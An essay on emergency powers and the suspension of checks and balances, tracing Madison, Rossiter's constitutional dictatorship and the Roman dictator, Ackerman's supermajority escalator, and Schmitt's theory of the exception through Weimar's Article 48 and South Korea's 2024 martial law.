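# Emergency powers and the suspension of checks in crises

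## How rival branches check one another, and what counts as an emergency

An emergency power is authority that a government may use only because someone, usually the government itself, claims that a crisis exists. Wars, insurrections, terrorist attacks, epidemics and natural disasters have served as grounds. The powers typically allow the executive (the president or cabinet, and the officials under them) to restrict movement and assembly, censor the press, search homes without a warrant or use soldiers inside the country. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2024) reports that about nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014. Such powers are also old. The Roman Republic gave a temporary dictator six months in power, and Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution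 let the president override parliament by decree.

Emergency powers weaken the separation of powers, the division of government among institutions that can each block or review the others. A state of emergency usually strengthens the executive at the expense of parliament and the courts, the bodies best placed to notice if the executive misuses its new authority. How much this matters depends on what parliament and the courts do in ordinary times.

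### Means and motive

James Madison wrote *The Federalist 51* (1788) to defend the proposed United States Constitution while the states decided whether to ratify it. He had concluded that written boundaries between the branches of government would not hold by themselves, so the structure of the government had to make the branches keep each other in place.

Madison argues that each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and no branch should control another's pay. Judges are a partial exception because they must be chosen for special qualifications, but permanent tenure soon removes any sense of obligation to those who appointed them. Independence makes resistance possible but doesn't ensure it, so Madison's central requirement is that the people who run each branch have "the necessary constitutional means,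 and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others".

Rival branches check one another when each has both the legal power and a motive to obstruct the others. The powers include a president's veto over legislation and a legislature's refusal to pass a bill. For the motive, Madison wanted to tie officeholders' personal interests to the rights of their office rather than rely on their public spirit, so that a senator who guards the Senate's powers also guards his own standing. As he put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Restraint that comes from competing parties with the power and the motive to stop one another can be called rivalry-based restraint. Madison treated it as a supplement to elections, which remained the primary control on government. In a federation, the states and the national government would also check each other.

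In 1788, Madison worried mostly about the legislature. He thought it naturally dominates in a republic, so he proposed dividing it into two chambers and strengthening the executive. He considered giving the president an absolute veto but hesitated, partly because a president might abuse it on "extraordinary occasions".

Five years later, Madison's emphasis had changed. Alexander Hamilton had defended President Washington's authority to proclaim neutrality in the war between Britain and France, and Madison answered him in *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4* (1793). He argued that war gives the executive an army to direct, public money to spend, more offices to hand out and glory. He concluded that the decision to go to war belonged to the legislature alone. His argument also poses a problem for his own mechanism of ambition checking ambition, although he did not say so there. If a crisis rewards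 the executive much more than its rivals, their ambitions are no longer evenly matched.

Checks between rival branches rest on the assumptions that a rival has the time and information to judge what the executive is doing, and that it gains something by resisting. An emergency strains both assumptions.

Emergencies leave legislatures and courts little time to check the executive. *National Emergency Powers* (2020), a report by the US Congressional Research Service, describes four aspects of an emergency. It is sudden and of unknown duration, it threatens life or well-being, it calls for immediate action, and someone has to perceive it as an emergency, though the law does not always settle who. Legislatures hold hearings and courts wait for cases to reach them, so both are poorly suited to acting that quickly. They also lack information. The executive commands the army, the police and the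 intelligence services, so legislatures and courts often have to ask it for the facts they need to judge its actions.

The European Court of Human Rights is reluctant to overrule governments on emergencies, partly because it considers national authorities better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists and what it requires. The court's *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) attributes this to the authorities' direct and continuous contact with events. This reasoning has less force for a country's own judges and legislators, who are much closer to events than an international court and can demand documents and witnesses.

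Ambition may not lead a rival branch to check the executive, even when the rival knows everything it needs to know. The German political scientist Karl Dietrich Bracher, in *Crisis Government*, an encyclopedia article of the 1960s, argued that emergency provisions tempt parties and parliaments to escape difficult or unpopular situations by leaving them to measures that nobody has to justify to the public. An ambitious legislator has reason to stand aside, because the executive takes the blame if the measure goes wrong and the legislator never had to vote for it.

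The two explanations call for different remedies. Faster procedures and access to secret material ought to help a legislature that did not intervene because it could not judge the emergency, but they would do little for one that preferred not to judge it.

### Delegation, deference and suspension

People who speak of the "suspension of checks" in a crisis may mean any of three different things.

Delegation is a legislature's grant of power to the executive by statute. The legislature exercises its check by voting on the grant, and it can vote again to amend or repeal it, although in the United States the president can veto the repeal. Some grants carry a sunset clause, which ends the power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970, which gave the president control over certain wages and prices, expired automatically in 1974. Others, like the Defense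 Production Act of 1950, stay permanently available. A third kind lies dormant until the president declares a national emergency, and since 1976 the National Emergencies Act has set the procedure for doing so. In 1973, a Senate committee found some 470 provisions of federal law that delegated extraordinary authority for emergencies, the vast majority of them dormant.

Deference is a legislature's or court's choice to accept the executive's judgment without testing it fully, while keeping the legal power to refuse. American law, for instance, does not define "national emergency". The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* describes how a court might respond if a litigant asked it whether one existed. The court might treat the matter as a political question, which judges leave to the elected branches, or infer from the missing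 definition that Congress meant to leave the judgment to the president. It could also rule on a particular action without deciding whether there was an emergency. Deference can also be partial, as when the European Court of Human Rights generally accepts a government's judgment that an emergency exists but still rules on whether the measures went further than the situation strictly required.

To suspend a right or a procedure is to formally stop it from binding the government for a time. Human rights treaties call this derogation. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29* (2001), which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires such measures to be exceptional, temporary, and no wider in duration, territory or content than the crisis demands. A state that derogates must immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has set aside and why.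 Some rights can never be suspended, including the right to life and the prohibitions of torture and slavery. Even in a natural catastrophe or a violent mass demonstration, the Committee considers the ordinary limits that the Covenant allows on movement and assembly generally sufficient without derogation. The United States Constitution is more restrictive and allows only habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine a detention, to be suspended in an emergency.

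Distinguishing delegation from deference affects what counts as evidence that rival branches stood down. A legislature that debates a broad grant of power, narrows it and sets an expiry date has delegated, but it may also have checked the executive quite effectively. If it instead passes whatever text the executive sends, it has formally delegated power but has also deferred.

### Real and declared emergencies

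A declared emergency is one that an official has formally proclaimed, whether or not the situation is urgent. A real emergency has to meet a factual test, and the European court's is as good as any. It requires an actual or imminent crisis that is exceptional, affects the whole population, threatens the organised life of the community, and is beyond what normal measures can handle. The UN Committee lets a state derogate only if the threat exists and the state has officially proclaimed it.

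Outside reviewers sometimes reject a government's claim that an emergency exists. After a group of colonels seized power in Greece in 1967, their government derogated from the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints under the Convention, concluded in 1969 that no public emergency justified this. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights reached the same conclusion about a state of emergency in Yerevan, because Armenia's government had not shown that demonstrations after an election threatened the life of the nation. These rulings are exceptions, as reviewers usually defer to governments. In both cases the reviewers also had a reason to look. The other side in the Greek case disputed the emergency in detail, whereas nobody disputed that one existed in the cases about Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, where reviewers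 accepted the governments' claims.

A proclamation of emergency can also be justified at first and stay in force after its cause has ended. President Truman proclaimed an emergency in December 1950 over the fighting in Korea, and it was still in force well into the Vietnam War. By 1973 the United States had four such proclamations in effect, the oldest dating from 1933. The European Court of Human Rights has never explicitly required that an emergency be temporary. A real emergency can also occur without a formal proclamation of one. The American Civil War came more than fifty years before the first presidential proclamation of a national emergency in the modern form, which Woodrow Wilson issued in 1917 about shipping.

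Who makes the declaration therefore matters a great deal. Bjørnskov and Voigt report that 59 percent of emergency constitutions gave the power to the head of state in 1950 and 81 percent did in 2017. The permitted grounds widened over the same period, with the share listing disasters rising from about 7 percent to more than a third. Some safeguards also became more common, and the share requiring another body to approve the declaration rose from 44 to 56 percent. In the rest, still a large minority, one office can decide to enlarge the executive's powers without formal approval from anyone else.

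### A clause, a statute, or neither

Governments can take emergency action under a constitutional clause, under a statute passed in advance, or without prior legal authority.

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law to meet a military necessity or to maintain public order by military force, and requires him to lift it if the National Assembly asks. The Martial Law Act allows "emergency" martial law, the most severe kind, only during hostilities or a disturbance that considerably impedes the work of government and the courts. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on the night of 3 December 2024. He said the Assembly had brought 22 impeachment motions against officials and was paralysing the state, according to I-CONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* recounts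 that lawmakers broke through a cordon of soldiers and police, and that at about one in the morning 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after he had imposed it.

Both of Madison's assumptions held that night. The lawmakers could assess Yoon's grounds without secret intelligence, because those grounds were largely complaints about their own conduct. They also had strong reason to resist a decree that had sent troops to the legislature. But their means of resisting was fragile, because they had to reach the chamber to vote.

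Other checks worked more slowly or failed. The constitutional court removed Yoon in April 2025 by a vote of 8 to 0, with no dissent on the merits, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. The cabinet had a right to deliberate beforehand but did not stop him. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports testimony that he only informed the 11 members he had called in, and a ruling that he violated the rights of nine others by calling them too late or not at all. An appeals court also held that he had sent drones over North Korea to create the conditions for martial law, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon's jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. Yoon denies any connection and says the flights were a response to North Korean provocations, including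 balloons loaded with rubbish.

The oldest American example of a standing statute dates from 1792. Farmers in western Pennsylvania and further south were resisting a federal tax on whiskey, and Congress passed a law that let the president call out the militia against insurrections if he first issued a proclamation warning the insurgents to stop. Washington issued one in August 1794, the resistance continued, and he took command of the force that put it down. The Congressional Research Service sees this as the beginning of a pattern in which Congress writes the power in advance and the president announces by proclamation, to Congress and everyone else, that he is now using it.

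Congress had not authorised much of what Abraham Lincoln did in the spring of 1861. It was out of session when he took office, and he delayed calling it back. In April he blockaded the ports of the seceding states, a measure that lawyers had until then thought unlawful outside a declared foreign war. In May he enlarged the army by 22,714 men and the navy by 18,000, and called for 42,032 volunteers to serve three years, although the Constitution gives the power to raise armies to Congress. When Congress met in July, he told it that he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. In his defence, he added that he had done nothing Congress could not have authorised. Congress approved the increase in forces, though it is hard to say how freely, since the war was under way and the alternative was to disband the troops. Scholars cited by the Congressional Research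 Service conclude that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court effectively restrained him.

### Where the accounts part

*Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* divides the usual answers to such cases into two camps. Legalists want an entirely lawful response and write constraints around emergency powers, while extralegalists hold that a serious enough crisis requires action outside the law. The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter, a legalist, defended "constitutional dictatorship", in which a constitution temporarily concentrates power to preserve itself, then withdraws that power. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, thought no existing law could govern a truly abnormal situation, which he called the exception. Others would leave the law unchanged, either because officials should obey it even in a crisis or because those who must break it should do so openly and submit to public judgment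 afterwards. The deference thesis is the claim that legislatures and courts ought to defer to the executive in national security emergencies.

These positions differ on whether law can govern a crisis at all. They also depend on factual claims, which can be checked against the record, about whether rival branches stand down in emergencies, why they do so (ignorance, fear, calculation or loyalty to the president's party), and whether they resist again once the danger has passed. Those who doubt that resistance returns describe a ratchet, in which the executive never fully gives back the power it gained.

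## Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship and its limits

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), Rossiter studied how the United States, Britain, France and Weimar Germany governed themselves through wars, rebellions and economic collapse. He used "dictatorship" in its older, Roman sense of near-absolute power that the holder gives back after the emergency. He was a committed democrat who thought that every free state had needed some version of the practice, and that a state without one would not survive its first real crisis.

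Rossiter argued that the institutions of a constitutional democracy suit peaceful times and may be unable to cope with a great crisis. He called debate, compromise and civil liberties "luxury products". The government must therefore change temporarily, to whatever degree it takes to overcome the danger, and the change always gives the government more power and the people fewer rights. But the strengthened government may act only to preserve the state's independence, the existing constitutional order and the people's liberties. Once it has ended the crisis and restored normal conditions, it disappears. For Rossiter, this temporary character separates Churchill's wartime powers from Hitler's.

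Rossiter's best evidence came from the Second World War. Congress handed the executive lawmaking power over prices, the government rationed goods and conscripted men, and the army ruled Hawaii. Americans still voted on schedule in 1942 and 1944, and by 1948 the government had dropped most of the controls. Rossiter concluded that a democracy could fight a total war and remain a democracy, which the American record supports. It doesn't support his stronger claim that emergency powers were indispensable to the result, because a democracy can survive a measure it never needed, such as the forced removal of tens of thousands of American citizens of Japanese descent from their homes on the Pacific coast. William Quirk, the law professor who introduced the 2002 edition, calls this probably the country's greatest abuse of emergency power.

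Rossiter also concluded that the separation of powers in Madison's design, which obstructs arbitrary government in normal times, can obstruct a quick response in a crisis for the same reason. The more completely a constitution separates powers, he argued, the harder it is to fuse them in an emergency and the more necessary the fusion becomes. In a cabinet system such as Britain's, ministers normally command a majority in parliament, so the two branches work together. An American president can't count on that cooperation. Rossiter therefore considered a cabinet dictatorship easier to establish than a presidential one, and more trustworthy. However, the blocking power that makes fusion hard also lets rivals refuse to prolong it, so a constitution that makes it easier to concentrate power in a crisis may offer less protection against that concentration becoming permanent.

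### The Roman office

Rossiter took republican Rome as his model because it divided power to an extreme degree but could, in grave danger, put one man above nearly all its checks. Two consuls headed the government for a year, and each could veto the other. The tribunes, who protected the plebeians (the common people), could block both consuls. Citizens could appeal to an assembly against serious sentences.

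The Senate usually began the process by proposing that the consuls name a dictator. The consuls could also propose it, but needed the Senate's approval. If the consuls did not act together, they drew lots to decide which of them would choose, and nobody could veto the choice. By custom a consul did not name himself. The Senate thus judged whether there was an emergency, a consul chose the dictator, and a third person ruled. An assembly then passed a law that conferred the dictator's command and defined its purpose. The process rarely took more than two or three days.

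Rossiter counted about ninety Roman dictatorships in three centuries, some fifty of them for war and at least four for civil strife. The others were for tasks such as holding elections or performing religious rites. A wartime dictator could conscript every man in Rome, execute people without appeal and issue decrees that had the force of law while he ruled. In the most famous case, which is partly legend, the farmer Cincinnatus left his plough, defeated an invader and went home after sixteen days.

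In Rossiter's account, the Roman dictatorship also had firm limits. A dictator served for at most six months, which Rossiter attributed to the early Romans' habit of fighting only in summer, and convention obliged him to resign as soon as he had finished his task. He needed the Senate's consent to draw money from the treasury. He could not start an offensive war, judge civil cases, enact permanent laws or alter the republic he was there to defend.

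The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. Rossiter points out that plebeian politicians had by then won a right of appeal against the dictator's sentences and a tribune's veto over him, which removed much of the office's purpose. Rome was also fighting further from home, where provincial governors already held wide powers. In 82 BC, the general L. Cornelius Sulla revived the title to end a civil war, with no outside limit on his term. According to the historian Velleius Paterculus, he treated his fellow citizens with a cruelty that earlier dictators had kept for Rome's most dangerous foreign enemies. Julius Caesar took the title four times and finally became dictator "for all time".

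Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine political writer, argued in his *Discourses on Livy*, written in the early sixteenth century, that the dictatorship had done Rome good and that the later tyrannies came from ambitious generals whose armies were loyal to them. A true dictator held power for a limited time and could not take authority away from the Senate or the people. Machiavelli also thought a republic needed such an office to protect its laws, because without a lawful remedy for emergencies, its leaders would break the law for good purposes and others would later use the same excuse for bad ones.

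Machiavelli is persuasive about the cause, since a general with a loyal army didn't need an old title to take the city. But the title still helped Caesar, who used it to make tyrannical rule look legitimate, according to the legal theorist Lukas van den Berge in *Roman Dictatorship*. It could do that only because earlier dictators had given it a good name.

### What the historians changed

Rossiter wrote that no dictator ever broke the six-month limit. Van den Berge, drawing on the legal historian Marc de Wilde, reports that six of the ninety-four recorded dictators stayed significantly longer, and that the surviving sources record no controversy over this. Ancient writers rarely mention the limit. Its prominence in modern accounts owes much to Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century German historian who tried to present the Roman constitution as a closed system of legal rules. The Romans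 seem to have cared more about the looser principle that a dictator should not stay longer than necessary.

There is also evidence against the rule that dictators could not change the constitution. Van den Berge cites the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, who identified seven dictators whose laws significantly changed the structure of government, particularly to settle civil unrest. In a later article, *Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night* (2013), Lazar argues that the Romans used the dictatorship cautiously but accepted it as legitimate, because they understood their government as flexible and had a tradition of innovation.

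Van den Berge thinks that informal restraints probably did more than legal ones to control dictators. He emphasises *fides publica*, the public trust that bound a magistrate in religion and morality as well as in law. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the six-month rule. Much of it comes from stories by Livy, who wrote centuries after the events and wanted to give examples of good and bad character. In one, a schoolmaster from a besieged town offers his pupils to a Roman general as hostages, and the general has the pupils whip him back to the town. The story shows what Romans admired, but it does not explain why any particular dictator gave up power.

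In *Dictator*, a detailed history of the office, Wilson finds that its holders rarely deviated from a set of core principles. So Rossiter was right that Rome repeatedly granted enormous power and got it back. His explanation is weaker, and it matters more to anyone who wants to copy the result. A modern legislature can enact a six-month deadline but not the Roman religion that helped restrain dictators. Rossiter partly recognized this. He wrote that despotic forms had served liberty in a state with "a high constitutional morality", and in the preface to the 1963 edition he admitted that his book made too much of law and too little of the sociology and psychology of crisis government.

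Van den Berge is more hopeful. He argues that formal limits can't anticipate every calamity, but that an official who oversteps them remains bound by the principles of justice beneath the legal order and must justify his actions. Lazar had made a related point in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship* (2009). She rejected the idea, which she associated with Schmitt, that a state is either under the rule of law or under one man's will, because laws are only one of several restraints on power. Both positions leave open who will demand the justification and what happens if nobody does.

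### Eleven tests and one Roman case

Besides drawing on the Roman example, Rossiter set out eleven criteria that citizens could use to judge any use of emergency powers. Three cover starting it, four cover conducting it and four cover ending it. He expected no government to meet them all perfectly, but he thought a government that wholly ignored any of them had abandoned the theory.

The case of L. Manlius Imperiosus is a good test because he exceeded his appointment. In 363 BC, during a plague, the Romans turned as a last resort to an old rite in which an official of the highest rank drove in a nail to appease the gods. No qualified official seems to have been available, so Manlius became dictator for this one purpose. He decided that he had been chosen for military reasons and acted as a full dictator until the tribunes unanimously opposed him and forced him to resign.

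| Stage | Rossiter's criterion | Manlius in 363 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 1. Begin only if it is necessary, or even indispensable, to preserve the state and its constitutional order. | Doubtful. The plague was serious, but the rite did not call for absolute power. |
| | 2. The future dictator must not decide to begin. | Met. He did not appoint himself. |
| | 3. Provide for the end at the start. | Met. By convention a dictator resigned once he had done his task. |
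| Operation | 4. Keep all uses of power within the constitution or the law. | Broken. He exceeded the purpose of his appointment. |
| | 5. Restrict rights and change procedures no more than the crisis absolutely requires. | Broken. He claimed military powers for a religious task. |
| | 6. Adopt no measure that is permanent in character or effect. | Met, though the Romans later used the office more and more for routine purposes. |
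| | 7. Govern through people who represent every group that wants to defend the constitutional order. | Not met. He ruled alone, and no plebeian had yet held the office. |
| Termination | 8. Hold officials responsible for everything they did. | Largely not met. Ex-dictators were exempt from the usual reckoning, except for staying too long. |
| | 9. The dictator must not decide when to end. | Met. The tribunes forced him out. |
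| | 10. Stop when the crisis is over. | Met, but only under pressure. |
| | 11. Return as completely as possible to earlier conditions. | Met. The ordinary magistrates carried on. |

Other officeholders restrained Manlius, not the legal definition of his task. They had both the power and the motive that Madison thought a rival needed. They could force a dictator out once his task was clearly finished, and they wanted to because they represented plebeians who distrusted the office as a weapon of the patricians, the hereditary upper class. The case was easy in one respect, because everyone in Rome could see whether Manlius had driven in the nail.

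American practice fails Rossiter's second and ninth criteria, because the president usually declares the emergency that enlarges his own powers. Rossiter excused Lincoln, who he thought had no alternative in 1861, but criticised the standing statutes that let later presidents do the same. He proposed that a president should be able to declare an emergency only provisionally, with Congress voting on it immediately and Congress alone deciding when it ended.

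Rossiter undermined this by also proposing to leave the president's inherent emergency power "intact and untrammeled". He doubted that any statute could limit a strong president in a crisis. If so, his fourth criterion, that emergency action must have a basis in law, does not constrain a president who claims inherent power, and the vote in Congress restrains only presidents who choose to rely on statutes.

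### The dangers Rossiter named

Rossiter called emergency powers "political and social dynamite" and described five dangers. The worst is that a temporary dictatorship becomes permanent, as when Napoleon III used the French state of siege, a form of martial law, to destroy the constitution. Emergency powers can also keep a privileged group in office without a coup. Rossiter noted that Rome's patricians used the dictatorship more than once to hold back the plebeians, and that British and American authorities had sometimes declared martial law for similar reasons. He also warned that individual officials may abuse their powers and that the people running the emergency will ask for more power than they need.

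The two remaining dangers develop more slowly. If a country sets aside its legislature or jury trials in every crisis, its citizens come to see these institutions as too weak to protect them, and the legislature may have trouble recovering its prestige. Rossiter also wrote that every constitutional government that had used emergency powers had been permanently changed, always toward a more powerful state. He accepted that some of these changes might be good, and gave the federal government's new role in agriculture after 1933 as a possible example. But he objected to making them during a crisis, when a country cannot deliberate properly and may find them hard to undo.

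Rossiter accepted this drawback. He wrote that it was better to become "one-tenth of a permanent dictatorship" while saving the rest of the constitutional order than to lose all of it. That is a reasonable choice for one crisis, but he expected more crises, and the losses could accumulate. If each crisis took a tenth of whatever constitutional government remained, seven would take more than half. He did not mean the figure literally, and we need later evidence on the ratchet to tell whether the losses add up. But a defence of emergency powers that considers one crisis at a time will miss any such accumulation.

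### An emergency with no end

All of this assumes that a crisis ends and that people can tell when it has. Quirk wrote his introduction in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and thought the war on terrorism did not fit that assumption. The Secretary of Defense had said that it would not end with a signing on the deck of the *Missouri*, the battleship on which Japan surrendered in 1945. Quirk concluded that most of Rossiter's criteria cannot be met in an open-ended emergency.

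Five of Rossiter's eleven criteria for constitutional dictatorship clearly depend on the emergency ending: the third, sixth, tenth and eleventh, and the eighth, because he wanted officials to answer for their conduct after the crisis rather than during it. The other six can still apply however long the danger lasts. A government can refuse to let the executive declare its own emergency, keep its measures within the law and restrict rights no more than necessary. But the five that fail include everything that made the dictatorship temporary, and Rossiter's defence of it rested on its being temporary.

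Quirk still accepted emergency powers because he thought the executive would use them whether or not the law recognised them. He wanted Congress to sit continuously and turn Rossiter's criteria into effective limits. He also quoted a later article in which Rossiter said that political maturity, rather than written rules, had made the American system work. Historians now say something similar about Rome, but this offers little guidance to a country whose legislators would rather not act.

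Rossiter warned in 1948 that emergency powers might become the rule in the atomic age, and that the temporary arrangements described in his book might become lasting peacetime institutions. He still called them temporary because he believed that ordinary constitutional government remained the norm in the United States, Britain and France.

Later writers have been less sure than Rossiter. In *Constitutional Dictatorship*, an article that shares his book's title, Levinson and Balkin define the term as a system that lets a person or institution make binding decisions and apply them "unhindered by timely legal checks". Their definition does not require the power to be temporary, and they find elements of it already in the modern presidency. The law professor David Rudenstine titled his 2013 reappraisal of Rossiter's book *Roman Roots for an Imperial Presidency*, using a common name for a presidency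 that has outgrown its constitutional limits.

### Ackerman's escalator

The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a limit on emergency powers that does not require anyone to know when the danger is over. *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) argues that neither the law of war nor the law of crime fits a terrorist attack, and that constitutions need a third framework, a limited "state of emergency". The president could act alone only briefly, while the legislature met to consider the emergency. A simple majority could then extend it for two or three months. The first renewal, for two more months, would require 60 percent of the votes, the next 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

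Ackerman's scheme reverses the effect of doing nothing. Under the American practice that Rossiter criticised, an emergency continues until someone ends it, so a legislator who avoids a difficult vote helps the executive. Under Ackerman's scheme, it lapses unless enough legislators vote for it. The number of members needed to stop it also falls over time. In a chamber of 100, it would take 50 to defeat the first vote, 41 the second, 31 the third and 21 any later one. After about six months, an emergency could therefore continue only with the consent of most of the opposition, provided the opposition held a substantial share of the seats.

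The escalator directly addresses the problem of motive in Madison's system. It needs only a minority to resist the president, and parties out of power usually have reasons to do so. A majority willing to defy a popular president is hard to get when the president's own party holds most of the seats. However, a fifth of the legislature could also end powers that the country still needed, or demand something unrelated in exchange for renewing them. The escalator would also do little while fear was widespread, because a frightened legislature can easily reach 80 percent.

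A reviewer of Ackerman's later book *Before the Next Attack*, in the magazine Commonweal, traced his escalator of rising majorities to South Africa's constitution, whose drafters were reacting to the previous regime's long abuse of emergency powers. South Africa's parliament can extend an emergency for up to three months at a time, first by a majority and afterwards by 60 percent. Ackerman also cited Rome as a precedent, and van den Berge faults him for repeating the old belief that rigid formal rules controlled the dictator. The error weakens the precedent more than the proposal, because the escalator doesn't rely on the ruler's sense of honour, though it does require the president to accept that a lost vote has ended his powers.

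In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the American constitutional lawyers Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge (2004) doubted that the scheme was plausible. They objected to the fashion for talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril, even for its own protection. They saw Ackerman as the most ambitious of a series of commentators who had built elaborate doctrines to attempt the impossible, and they asked whether his list of emergency measures was open-ended. This is a serious difficulty because the escalator limits how long an emergency lasts but not what the government may do during it, and a government can detain a great many people in two months. Rossiter's fifth criterion, which confines each measure to what the crisis requires, would still be necessary, and a vote on renewal doesn't enforce it.

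In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman (2004) replied to his critics that he was building on existing practice. Governors regularly declare emergencies after natural disasters, and presidents do so in response to foreign crises and terrorist threats. He wanted to use this practice to restrain presidential war talk, so that after the next attack the president would ask Congress for a limited state of emergency instead of announcing a war. He conceded that his critics had identified many real problems.

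The reply makes the proposal look less unusual, but existing practice is also a large part of the problem. Truman's Korean War proclamation was a familiar kind of declaration too, and it stayed in force long after the war. Ackerman would add a requirement that Congress renew an emergency by increasingly large majorities, but a president could avoid those votes by calling the next attack a war.

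## Schmitt on the exception, and the Weimar Republic

Rossiter and Ackerman believed that law could govern an emergency if a country adopted the right rules in advance. Schmitt (1922), in *Political Theology*, denied this for the most extreme cases. The book opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By an exception he meant a crisis in which someone suspends the entire legal order, and he wrote that many police measures and emergency decrees fall short of this.

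Schmitt taught constitutional law in the Weimar Republic, the democracy that Germany set up in 1919 and Hitler destroyed in 1933. He wrote about the Republic's emergency clause, Article 48, for about ten years and defended one of its most disputed uses in court, so the clause's history is a good test of his theory.

### From the legal norm to the sovereign

Schmitt's argument has four steps.

1. Legal norms presuppose a normal situation. A general rule needs an everyday order of life to which officials can apply it, and no rule applies to chaos.
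2. No norm can foresee the extreme case. Lawmakers can't list the details of a future emergency or the measures that will end it. At most, a constitution can indicate who may act.
3. Someone must therefore decide whether the case is extreme and what to do about it. Existing law cannot settle this, because the question is whether existing law should still apply.
4. Whoever can make that decision is sovereign. He stands outside the normal legal system but still belongs to it, since he decides whether to suspend the constitution.

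Schmitt concluded that every legal order ultimately rests on a decision rather than a norm. His main opponent was Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist who held that a norm can get its validity only from a higher norm, and that the state is simply the legal order. Schmitt thought that liberals try to avoid the question of who finally decides by writing constitutions that divide power among bodies that control one another.

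Schmitt was right that law needs some order to work. A court cannot summon witnesses across a front line. But order comes in degrees, and a rebellion may close the courts in one province while judges elsewhere keep hearing cases. His argument gives no reason to suspend the law in both.

Schmitt was also right that nobody can foresee the next emergency in detail, but many limits don't depend on foreseeing it. A legislature can ban torture, set an expiry date or require a vote every two months without knowing whether the next crisis will be a war or an epidemic.

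The weakest part of Schmitt's argument is the inference that there must be a single decider. He relied on Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist who considered sovereignty indivisible. Bodin reasoned that if a prince had to consult a senate before suspending a law, prince and people would rule by turns, which he thought contrary to all reason. Yet Rome's Senate and consuls made the decision jointly for three centuries. When several bodies share the decision, Schmitt's definition does not identify a sovereign. The definition also fits poorly with events in South Korea in December 2024, when the National Assembly overruled the president within hours. Schmitt could answer that the Assembly proved to be sovereign that night, but then "sovereign" would mean only whoever prevailed.

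The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010) raises a further objection, that a legal system can provide for emergencies without a ruler above the law. Legal systems contain norms of competence, which determine who has the authority to interpret and apply the other rules. A constitution can therefore assign the decision on an emergency to a particular body and limit the means that body may use.

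Schmitt answered that naming the person who may act does not settle when he should act or what he should do, and that if nobody controls him, he is the sovereign. He conceded that time limits, lists of permitted powers and supervision by another body would make the question of sovereignty less important, but argued that they would not remove it, because a crisis could still exceed what the lawmakers had provided for. He thought that whether such crises could be eliminated was not a legal question.

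Schmitt was right on a narrower point, that legal authority to decide is no use unless people obey the decision. In March 1920, right-wing rebels led by Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of disaffected soldiers, and the government fled to Stuttgart. Article 48 authorised President Friedrich Ebert to use the army, but Rossiter recounts that Ebert did not trust it to fight its own men. A general strike by the trade unions defeated the coup. But the need for obedience doesn't show that whoever people obey has any right to rule, or that a constitution should give him unlimited power in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many present-day democracies have nobody who could successfully suspend the whole legal order, and it would be odd to conclude that they have no law.

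Schmitt's theory has another difficulty in a divided country, where people disagree about what counts as normal. A sovereign who restores "normality" there must choose one group's idea of it and probably impose it by force.

### Defending a constitution or founding one

Schmitt had distinguished two kinds of dictator a year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictator receives a temporary commission to defend an existing constitution, and may use force outside the law. The Roman dictator was one, and Schmitt gave Lincoln as a modern example. Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship is largely the same idea, with more rules.

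A sovereign dictator sets aside the old constitution to create a new one. Schmitt's chief example was the governments of the French Revolution, which used dictatorial methods to create conditions in which a new constitution could take effect. They claimed to act for the French people while ruling them by force. Schmitt considered sovereign dictatorship a democratic institution because he thought that a people could exist before it had a constitution, and that it had the right to give itself one. But until new procedures replace the old ones, the people have no formal way to confirm or deny that the dictator speaks for them.

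Schmitt treated the German president's powers under Article 48 as commissarial, meaning that the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it. The distinction between suspending and abolishing depends on the dictator's aim. An attempt to rescue the constitution can at first look much like an attempt to replace it, because both may begin with soldiers in the streets, closed newspapers and a promise to restore order.

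### What Article 48 allowed

Article 48 let the president take "the measures necessary" to restore public safety and order if they were seriously disturbed or endangered. He could use the army and temporarily suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free expression, assembly and property. He had to inform the Reichstag, the elected chamber, immediately and revoke his measures if it demanded this. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign his orders, and the cabinet needed the Reichstag's confidence. The article left the details to a law that the Reichstag never passed.

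Another article let the president dissolve the Reichstag. New elections followed, but in the meantime he could govern for up to three months without the chamber that was supposed to supervise him. Rossiter called this combination a fatal mistake and perhaps the constitution's worst defect.

The Weimar constitution's drafters met in 1919 amid uprisings and near anarchy. They borrowed from the old empire's "state of war", which had given the army control over civilians, but put civilian officials in charge instead. An Independent Socialist delegate, Dr. Cohn, complained that the assembly assumed a loyal democrat would always be president, but few delegates took up his point.

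Under President Ebert, a Social Democrat, governments used Article 48 more than 130 times in the Republic's first five years, mostly against insurrections. They suppressed left-wing revolts much more readily than right-wing ones, partly because the army sympathized with the right. In October 1922, Ebert also used the article to ban currency speculation, though its drafters had not had economic measures in mind.

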